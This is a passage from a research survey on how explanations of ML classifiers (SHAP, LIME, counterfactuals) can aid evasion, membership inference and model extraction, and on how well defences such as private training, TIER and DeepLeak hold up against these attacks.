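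Successful evasion guided by attributions required changing three or four features on average. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to change few features because each change may need manual work and can make the file look unusual to an anomaly detector. They describe the altered files as runnable but do not report running them.

### Images

*EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) uses SHAP to improve seven existing attacks on image classifiers. The method takes an image that one of these attacks has already altered and restores the pixels whose attributions pointed away from the correct class, unless that would undo a successful evasion. If the classifier still classifies the image correctly, the method alters pixels whose attributions supported the correct class, within the same limit on the total change.

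The average evasion rate rose by 28.78 percentage points for a network trained on MNIST and by 6.23 for one trained on CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 network that its developers had trained to resist attacks, it rose by 5.41. These averages hide large differences:

| Target | Existing attack | Evasion rate alone | With EG-Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One gradient step | 28% | 90% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 99.1% | 99.7% |
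| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 14% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Explanations added almost nothing to Carlini–Wagner, a strong attack that uses the network's gradients, so an attacker who has the gradients doesn't need the explanations. Explanations doubled the success of HopSkipJump, which needs only labels. But Amich and Eshete computed the attributions with SHAP's Deep Explainer, which works through a network's layers, so an attacker who sees only labels would have needed another way to get the attributions.

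EG-Booster also queries the model again after each pixel it restores, which can take hundreds or thousands of queries per image. The existing attacks didn't use these extra queries. Comparing EG-Booster with a version that restored and altered random pixels, using the same number of queries, would show how much the attributions contributed.

Every altered input in these tests was still a valid image, because any grid of allowed pixel values is one. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021), an earlier study by the same pair, also attacked models trained on malware traces. Across all its models, explanations lowered accuracy under attack by a further 13.4% on average. Evasion was complete for almost all the malware models, probably because their features are yes-or-no values that a single change can flip. Changing a program so that its behavior matches the flipped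 values is much harder than flipping them in a table.

### Industrial network traffic

Sánchez Collado attacked a linear support-vector machine and a random forest that detect intrusions in Modbus, a protocol for industrial equipment. The attacker had perfect knowledge of both models and changed the two most important of six features, which were the same two for each model. The table shows the share of malicious records that each detector caught before and after the change.

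| Type of intrusion | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 95%, then 0% | 95%, then 1% |
| Data modification | 89%, then 0% | 89%, then 100% |
| Man in the middle | 0%, then 0% | 6%, then 0% |

The change that hid data modification from the linear model made it more visible to the random forest. The man-in-the-middle attacks barely needed hiding.

Unlike the image study, this one tests whether the explanation identified the most damaging features. Sánchez Collado applied the same change to all 15 possible pairs, and the pair that SHAP ranked highest did the most damage. But an attacker who can test a detector could find that pair without SHAP by trying all 15. The explanation would save far more work on a classifier like the one Rosenberg and colleagues attacked, whose 2,381 features form about 2.8 million pairs.

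Sánchez Collado carried out the attack only in feature space, keeping each value within the range found in the data but building no working packets. The changes were also large, up to 59% of one feature's range and 40% of the other's. One of the two features specifies which part of a device's memory a message addresses, so changing it could change what the intrusion does.

### Whose explanation the attacker uses

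None of these attacks used an explanation returned by a service. Rosenberg and colleagues explained a surrogate model, and the other two studies computed explanations from the target using access that outsiders don't normally have. Kuppa and Le-Khac's antivirus experiment did use returned counterfactuals, but it included no comparison that isolates their effect.

Rosenberg and colleagues nevertheless warn that people who call for more interpretable classifiers should consider the added vulnerability. Their own attack would work just as well against a provider that explains nothing, because the surrogate's explanations were a good substitute for the target's. Even when the surrogate had different training data and only some of the target's features, the two models' feature rankings had a rank correlation of 0.64 to 0.68.

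Withholding explanations stops only an attacker who depends on the service for them, most likely someone without enough data to train a surrogate. A recourse tool that lets users hold some features fixed is especially helpful to this attacker, who can hold b fixed and receive (1/3, 1) directly.

Attacks on physical objects raise the same question. Sánchez Collado built a system that aims a laser at the status lights on industrial control panels to mislead a classifier that reads them through a camera. A Grad-CAM map from the classifier or a surrogate shows where to aim. Sánchez Collado notes that a deployed system may not offer these maps, in which case the attacker would need the surrogate.

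### Fooling the classifier and the analyst

An attacker who wants to get past an automatic filter needs only a wrong label. If an analyst also reads the explanation, the attacker has to consider whether it will look right. Vadillo and colleagues distinguish several combinations:

- The label is wrong and the explanation supports it. This can persuade someone who is unable to judge the input independently.
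- The label is wrong and the explanation fits some third class. People are likely to notice the mismatch.
- The label is wrong but the explanation fits the true class. A careful reader will see the conflict unless the explanation is vague enough to fit both classes.
- The label is right but the explanation is wrong, so a rejected applicant, for instance, tries to fix the wrong thing.

In the running example, the flagged input (1, 1) has Shapley values of 1.5 and 2.0. An evader who can change only a reaches (1/3, 1), with values of −0.5 and 2.0. The analyst then sees an unflagged file with strong evidence against it from b. An evader who can change both features reaches (0.76, 0.68), with values of 0.78 and 0.72. An analyst could easily accept such weak evidence from two features for a harmless file. The problem-space constraint therefore means that evasion requires a larger change to the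 input, and it can also make the explanation harder to believe.

Which combination works depends on who sees the output. Vadillo and colleagues expect almost any attack to fool a user with no expertise. They expect an expert to notice a plainly wrong label or explanation, so an attack on an expert has to rely on ambiguity. Where nobody has time to check the output, the explanation makes no difference. Vadillo and colleagues also describe an attack that exploits an expert's mistake. If a doctor has misread a scan and the model is right, the attacker can alter the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor.

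This framework is conceptual and doesn't show how hard such inputs are to make. Mia and Pritom provide some evidence from security data, though only for attacks that change the explanation and keep the label. Two of their six attacks altered the input, and both almost always failed. One was meant to reorder SHAP's ranking of the features, but the rank correlation between the old and new rankings never fell below 0.92. The other succeeded for 8% of records in a dataset of fraudulent shopping sites and for none in the other three datasets.

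The second attack's inventors had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on malware but published no code, so Mia and Pritom rebuilt the attack. Differences between the two versions may explain some of the gap. The successful changes were also unrealistic, since they included domain names whose length was not a whole number.

The other four attacks tampered with the model, its outputs or the explainer's reference data, and they hid the chosen feature much more reliably. In an intrusion detector, one of them cut LIME's score for the feature recording failed logins from 0.35 to 0.14, moving it from first to third place, though the model's F1 score also fell from 82% to 77%. An outsider who can only submit inputs could not carry out these attacks.

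These results leave open how hard it is to change the label and control the explanation together. Kuppa and Le-Khac's 2020 attack changed both on security data, and TSEF changed the label on time series while keeping the explanation close to the original.

### How far attributions shift

An attack can also disturb the explanation without being designed to. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) measured this for random forests and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on one dataset of phishing addresses and three of network traffic. The attacks moved each feature by at most 0.3 standard deviations.

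The ZOO attack estimates gradients by making small changes to the features. XGBoost's output is constant between thresholds, so most of these changes have no effect and the attack moves almost at random. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under ZOO was 98%, the same as without an attack. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, accuracy fell to 36%. A developer who tested only with ZOO would have thought the model was almost immune to attack.

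The Shapley values moved even when ZOO failed to change the predictions. Rajhans and Khawarey summarise this movement in an Explainability Stability Index:

ESI = 1 − the average of D(ε)/D(ε_max) over all ε from 0 to ε_max,

where D(ε) is the average change in a feature's Shapley value when the attacker may move each feature by up to ε. They consider higher scores more stable. Under ZOO, random forests scored 0.14 to 0.29 and XGBoost 0.06 to 0.16.

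The index measures only the shape of the drift. If the drift grows in a straight line, the index is 0.5 whether the Shapley values move by 0.01 or by 10. A low score means the explanations had moved almost as far under the smallest change as under the largest. With the ten values of ε that Rajhans and Khawarey used, if the drift never decreases, the lowest possible score is about 0.056. XGBoost scored 0.056 on a dataset of encrypted traffic.

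On the same dataset, the order of the models reversed under Square Attack, with XGBoost at 0.176 and the random forest at 0.093. Rajhans and Khawarey call this an artefact, because XGBoost's Shapley values had moved about ten times as far as the random forest's. But they note that XGBoost's values are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probability. XGBoost's largest average drift here was about 0.1 in log-odds, which changes a probability of 0.98 by only 0.002. The random forest's average drift was 0.008 to 0.010. So neither the index nor the raw drift shows which model's explanations are more stable.

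The attacks also changed every feature independently, which could produce impossible records, such as a connection with more packets than bytes. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, uses stricter rules. It alters only selected traffic features and accepts an altered record only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence changes by at most 0.05. Any shift in the explanation therefore can't result from a change in the predicted class.

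Better attribution methods can reduce such shifts. The method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) was about 90 times as stable as the next best on ImageNet photographs when an attacker tried to change the explanation but not the prediction. This protects an analyst from a misleading explanation but does not hinder an evader who uses the explanation as a guide, since a stable and accurate explanation is useful to both.

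### Detecting attacks by their explanations

Shifts in attributions can also help defenders. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that adversarial changes to images often create a few features with very high attributions, which account for the wrong label. A defender can mask these features step by step and watch the prediction. A label that depends on a few altered pixels should change sooner than the label of an ordinary image, which has other evidence to support it. Attacks that would work on physical objects were easier to detect because they concentrate the high attributions even more.

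A detector in use doesn't have the original input, so it can't measure the shift directly and has to compare the attributions with normal ones. In the running example, the unflagged input (1/3, 1) stands out because its Shapley value for b is 2.0. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, only about 2% of unflagged inputs have a b of 0.95 or more. A rule that sent all of these to an analyst would catch this evasion but miss (0.76, 0.68). In a service that passes a million harmless files a day, it could also send about 20,000 of them for review.

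Ordinary variation in traffic might also cause false alarms by shifting the Shapley values. In Rajhans and Khawarey's results, ZOO's changes to XGBoost's inputs shifted them even though the changes were close to random noise.

Mia and Pritom list two earlier detectors of this kind, one based on SHAP values inside a neural network and the other on LIME. A fair test of either would use an attacker who knows about the detector. Rosenberg and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini used the Carlini–Wagner attack to defeat a related defence, which strengthened the neurons that respond to recognisable attributes in an image. A detector that looks for unusual explanations would also have to work against attacks like TSEF.

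## What each defence protects and what it leaves open

A provider can defend a classifier while training it, while computing explanations, while returning predictions, or through rules on who may query the service and keep its answers. Different defences protect the training records, the explainer's reference data, the model, or the person whose input the service explains. A defence can block one way of obtaining explanations and leave another open. For example, blurring the service's attributions does not stop an attacker from running LIME by querying the service.

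### Private training

Differentially private training usually caps each record's contribution to a training step and adds random noise to the total. In the running example, a training step on (1, 0.6) changed the two weights and the constant by (0.20, 0.12, 0.20), a change of length 0.31. A cap of 0.1 shrinks that change to about a third, and noise of a similar size then makes it hard to tell whether the record took part.

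An explanation computed only from a private model inherits the model's guarantee, whatever the explanation method. Let D and D′ be training sets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of explanations for an input x. If T is the set of models whose explanation of x falls in S, then

Pr[φ(f_D, x) ∈ S] = Pr[f_D ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[f_D′ ∈ T] = e^ε Pr[φ(f_D′, x) ∈ S].

Practical methods add a tiny term, δ, to the right-hand side. If S contains the explanations that make an attacker answer "member", the formula limits the true-positive rate to e^ε times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can find at most 0.27% of members when ε is 1 and 2% when ε is 3. When ε is 8, the formula gives 298%, which is no limit. Attacks may still fail against such a model, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will.

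Because the guarantee applies to the model itself, it holds for explanations whether the service returns them, they leak later or an attacker computes them. It doesn't cover an explainer that uses other private data, such as the stored records that NICE copied in *Explanations Leak*.

It doesn't protect the model from copying either. If noise turns the example classifier's weights into 3.1 and 3.9, a gradient query returns 3.1 and 3.9, which are the weights of the model the provider uses. It also doesn't protect the explained input, because the customer's record was never part of the training data. An attacker who has the customer's Shapley report can calibrate on the noisy model with their own queries and work backwards from the report to the record as before.

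Differentially private training gives little protection against poisoning. It limits how much one record can change the probability of any training outcome to a factor of e^ε, but for m records the limit rises to e^(mε). At ε = 1, ten poisoned records could change a probability by a factor of up to about 22,000.

Private training reduces accuracy. On the Wi-Fi readings in *Explanations Leak*, the model was 100% accurate without it, 86% accurate at ε = 10 and 40% accurate at ε = 1.

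### Private reference data

Some explainers fit a local formula to a set of real records, often part of the training data. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, protect those records separately. Their method fits the formula by gradient descent, a series of small corrections, and adds noise to each correction. It also limits the weight of each reference record, so that no single record out of m can change a correction by more than a constant divided by m. The method can therefore add less noise when the reference set is large, but it has to add more when there are many features.

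Every new explanation uses up some privacy. If each of 100 explanations has an ε of 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 10, which guarantees almost nothing. Tighter accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with every answer. Patel and colleagues slow this down in several ways:

- If a new input is very close to one that the service has already explained, the service repeats the old explanation at no cost.
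- Otherwise, it starts from the most suitable old explanation, which usually leaves fewer corrections to make.
- It stops early. With 100 million reference records, the bound on the error is 0.19 after 10,000 corrections and 0.22 after 1,000. The privacy cost grows with the square root of the number of corrections, so the shorter run costs about a third as much.
- Once the budget is gone, it builds new explanations from the old ones and stops consulting the records.

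Kuppa and Le-Khac's noise defence had no privacy budget, so an attacker might have averaged the noise away. Here the total ε limits what an attacker can learn, however many answers they collect. But an attacker could use up the budget on useless queries about one kind of input, leaving honest users who ask about other kinds with poorer explanations.

The two protections also interfere with each other. Patel and colleagues found that stronger privacy for the model made the explanations worse, because a noisier decision boundary is harder to fit.

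### Training against one attack

TIER is a training method aimed at Liu and colleagues' attack, which removes the pixels an attribution marks as important and watches the model's confidence fall. Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, have the developer run a similar procedure during training. At each step, the method masks the 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels with the largest gradients and adds two penalties to the ordinary training error:

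L = L_error + λ(L_shift + βL_var).

L_shift measures how far the predictions move after the masking, L_var measures how much the fall in confidence varies between images, and λ and β set their weights.

Without a defence, the attack's accuracy on balanced data was 62% to 87% across five image datasets and seven attribution methods. With TIER it was 52% to 60%. The model lost some accuracy, but far less than with private training:

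| Images | No defence | TIER | Private training, ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 75% | 74% | 26% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 63% | 62% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 77% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 42% | 14% |
| OpenForensics (real and forged faces) | 70% | 67% | 26% |

The last column is a weak benchmark. The private model is right only 26% of the time on OpenForensics, which has two classes, so reversing its answers would give 74% accuracy, higher than the undefended model's. *DeepLeak* trained privately on CIFAR-10 at a much stricter ε of 8 and lost only 10% of its accuracy. Dataset size may partly explain the difference, since private training does worse on small datasets and Sharma and colleagues used at most 10,000 training images.

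TIER changes the model, so it should also help against attributions that an attacker computes. It offers no formal guarantee, and it makes the attributions less informative about the model. One measure of faithfulness is whether removing highly scored pixels changes the prediction more than removing others, with 0 meaning no relation. This score was between 0 and 0.11 without TIER and between −0.07 and 0.04 with it. The maps still looked similar to the originals, so a user would probably not notice the change.

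### Hardening the explanation

*DeepLeak* covers 15 explanation methods and leaves the model unchanged. It first measures how much each method leaks, using an attack based only on the explanation, without the label or the confidence. The attacker trains a shadow model, generates explanations for its members and non-members, and trains a second network to tell the two sets of explanations apart.

On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, this attack found more members than Liu and colleagues' attack did for six of the seven methods both tested, but on CIFAR-100 it found fewer for five of the seven. The paper's headline figure is that default settings leak up to 74.9% more than earlier work had reported.

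The attack has unusual advantages because the attacker already has some of the target's training data and the result is the best of 20 runs. When the attacker had none of that data, the share of members found through LIME on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, though it rose slightly for some other methods.

The attacker's non-members also come from a different source than the members. When both came from the same source, the attack found at most 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10. If the non-members in the final test also came from a different source, the attack might have been detecting a picture's source rather than whether the model had trained on it.

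The defence depends on the explanation method. If the method has adjustable settings, such as the number of regions into which LIME divides a picture, *DeepLeak* searches for settings that leak little. Otherwise it changes the scores in three steps. Suppose three pixels score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05:

1. Clipping at 0.5 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, which hides unusually large scores.
2. Masking everything below 0.1 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.
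3. Adding noise might give 0.46, 0.33 and 0.02.

*DeepLeak* reports that these changes cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The table shows the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate and includes private training at an ε of 8 to 10 for comparison.

| Explanation | Images | Default | Hardened | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | CIFAR-10 | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LIME | Traffic signs | 21.5% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
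| Integrated Gradients | Traffic signs | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| ProtoDash (shows similar stored examples) | Traffic signs | 53.0% | 0% | 14.2% |
| Anchors (shows regions that fix the prediction) | CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 62.3% |

A large relative cut can still leave a serious leak, as it did for Anchors and Integrated Gradients. The rise to 62.3% under private training is another reason to suspect that the attack works partly by recognising the pictures. An Anchors explanation depends on the picture as well as the model, and private training doesn't hide the picture.

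*DeepLeak* reports an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. It measures utility by sensitivity, the amount an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and counts lower sensitivity as better. The 3.3% is the average over the eight of 45 cases in which sensitivity rose. Sensitivity doesn't show whether a hardened explanation still identifies the right features, because a service that returned the same useless explanation for every input would have a sensitivity of 0.

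#### Other changes to explanations

Adding noise to attributions can protect the explained input. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Allana, Dara and colleagues tested this defence, private training and training on synthetic data against Duddu and Boutet's attack on sensitive attributes. In the best case, the risk fell by 49.47% without harm to the model or the explanations.

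Noise did much less against extraction. Oksuz and colleagues report that when Yan and colleagues made small, deliberately misleading changes to attributions, the surrogate's accuracy changed by only 0.49 points on house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. A surrogate learns from thousands of explanations, so small errors in each one may matter little. Noise also can't remove more accuracy than the explanations added, so if a surrogate trained on labels alone is nearly as good, even noise that made the explanations useless would barely hurt the attacker.

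Differentially private counterfactuals protected better against model extraction. Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into a counterfactual generator, and Oksuz and colleagues report that surrogates trained on its counterfactuals agreed with the target little more than surrogates trained without any. This protection is a side effect of less precise counterfactuals and is not guaranteed.

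Like XRand's reshuffled rankings, all these changes affect only the explanations that the provider releases.

### Masking the prediction

MemGuard alters the confidences a service returns so that a membership attack trained on ordinary confidences makes wrong predictions from them. It does not change the attributions. In Liu and colleagues' test, attacks guided by LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885. Similarly, in Sharma and colleagues' test, an attack using SmoothGrad on CIFAR-100 was 85% accurate with or without MemGuard.

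Oksuz and colleagues blame the unprotected attributions. Another possible reason is that MemGuard is designed to mislead a classifier that uses one set of confidence scores, while this attack uses many sets.

An explanation can reveal the exact score that a provider has masked. Shapley values, for example, add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline score, so a caller who knows the baseline can calculate the masked score. A provider therefore has to test its predictions and explanations together.

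### Limiting queries and access

Query limits protect the model by making extraction slow. Suppose a service allows ten explained queries per account per day. With one account, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would take 100 days, and MEGEX, which needs millions, would take centuries. But Khouna and colleagues rebuilt a random forest in about 130 queries, which 13 accounts could send in one day. One exact counterfactual is enough to copy a linear model, and XposedMIA needs only one explanation per person, so no limit that still lets customers use the service would stop either attack.

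Attackers can also evade detection. PRADA, for example, flags sequences of queries that don't resemble ordinary use, but Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an extraction attack with few queries can look legitimate, and that an attacker can spread queries over several identities. Extra accounts are harder to open at a bank that checks passports than on a free file scanner.

A stricter rule is to explain only real decisions. Applicants would get an explanation of their own refusal but could not submit invented applications. This would block most of the extraction attacks, which rely on freely chosen inputs, and would stop someone from probing for a colleague's record. The GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't require more than this. The rule would not suit a recourse tool that lets people try out different plans.

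For stored reports, which query limits can't protect, Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary security controls: authentication, access only for staff who need it, encryption, retention limits and logs. These protect the person the report describes but don't cover the copy in that person's own mailbox, so it also helps to include fewer exact numbers. Providers should restrict access to influence scores and other quantities from training in the same way. They should test a global surrogate before releasing it, because they can't withdraw it afterwards.

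### Defences against each attack

A dash means that the studies behind the defence didn't test it against that attack.

| Defence | Membership inference | Extraction | Reconstructing the input | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Proven limit if ε is small | No | No | Only against very few records | No |
| Private reference data | Proven limit for reference records only | No | No | No | No |
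| TIER | Reduced in tests | – | – | – | – |
| *DeepLeak* | Reduced in tests | – | – | – | – |
| Private counterfactuals | Proven limit if the whole process is private | Reduced in tests | – | – | – |
| Noise on attributions | Reduced in *DeepLeak*'s tests | Almost no effect | Sensitive attributes harder to infer | XRand weakened backdoors | – |
| MemGuard | Only against attacks on predictions | – | – | – | – |
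| Query limits | Slow down mass checks | Slow down attacks with many queries | Slow down calibration | Slow down study of the model | Slow down trial and error |
| Access and retention rules | Protect stored reports | Protect stored reports | Protect stored reports | No | No |

The evasion column is nearly empty because most of these defences hide who is in the training data or what the model's parameters are. An evader only needs to know which features matter, and honest users need that information too.

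### What honest users lose

Counterfactual advice can stop working when a model is retrained with fresh noise. Suppose the example service tells someone at (1, 1) to move to (0.76, 0.68), then retrains privately. The noise gives the new model weights of 3.1 and 4.1 and a constant of −4.9. The recommended point now scores 2.36 + 2.79 − 4.9, or about 0.24, so the model flags a person who followed the service's advice. The service could have recommended (0.7, 0.6), which both models leave unflagged, but that requires a change of 0.5 instead of 0.4. It could also promise to honour its earlier advice. K-anonymous counterfactuals can mislead people even without retraining.

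*Explanations Leak* reports that private training barely affected the quality of counterfactuals. On the brainwave data, the average distance to the counterfactual stayed between 5.78 and 6.22 at every ε. But distance measures how much people would have to change to follow the advice, not whether the change is worthwhile. At ε = 1 the model was wrong about 18% of records, up from 4%, so more people would have received advice on how to reverse a decision that was wrong in the first place.

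Providers could limit this damage by giving different people different explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that the review by Allana and colleagues recommends role-based access. An auditor might see exact attributions under supervision, because finding a fault requires precision. An applicant might see just the two main reasons, since they may have no use for 30 Shapley values.

The argument for equal disclosure is that the applicant is the one with a decision to contest. If the bank sees exact figures and the applicant sees a summary, the applicant can't check the summary. The provider also sets the access tiers, and a provider with a biased model has a reason to make them restrictive. Tiers may not keep attackers out either, since a skilled outsider can often compute an explanation and an intruder can steal an analyst's password, but honest applicants can't get around the tiers in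 these ways.

It is probably better to give everyone a full explanation of any decision about them, but let only supervised users explore the model with arbitrary inputs. Disputes over trade secrets would still go to an authority or a court, as EU law already requires.

### Attackers who know the defence

Oksuz and colleagues criticise researchers for often testing altered explanations against a fixed attacker. A real attacker could adapt by averaging repeated answers, training on defended explanations or generating their own explanations. The proofs for private training and private reference data cover all such attackers, within the limits set by ε.

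*DeepLeak* searches for settings that defeat a fixed attack network. An attacker who knew those settings could apply them to a shadow model and train a new network on the results. Measuring leakage against that attacker would give more convincing figures than the reported ones.

Sharma and colleagues put TIER through a harder test, training an attack on 80% of the defended model's own members and non-members and trying it on the rest. On the traffic signs, the attack's accuracy fell from 89% without TIER to 51% with it. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 71% to 58%, but the AUC was still 0.69, so some membership information still leaked.

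One result also suggests that TIER sometimes reverses the leak. When Sharma and colleagues masked 10% of the pixels in CIFAR-100 pictures, the undefended model's predictions shifted more for members than for non-members (2.6 against 2.2). With TIER, they shifted less for members (0.12 against 0.18). An attacker who learned from an undefended shadow model that larger shifts indicate membership would therefore mistake members for non-members and vice versa, making the defence look stronger than it is. An attacker who trained the shadow model with TIER would learn the reversed rule.

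Allana and colleagues describe a defence for images, developed by Jeong and colleagues, in which one network adds noise to a face recognition model's explanations while another tries to rebuild the faces from them. Very little noise was enough to reduce the leak, and the provider didn't have to retrain the model. The defence has at least been tested against an attacker that works on protected explanations, though a different inversion network might still recover facial information that this one could not.
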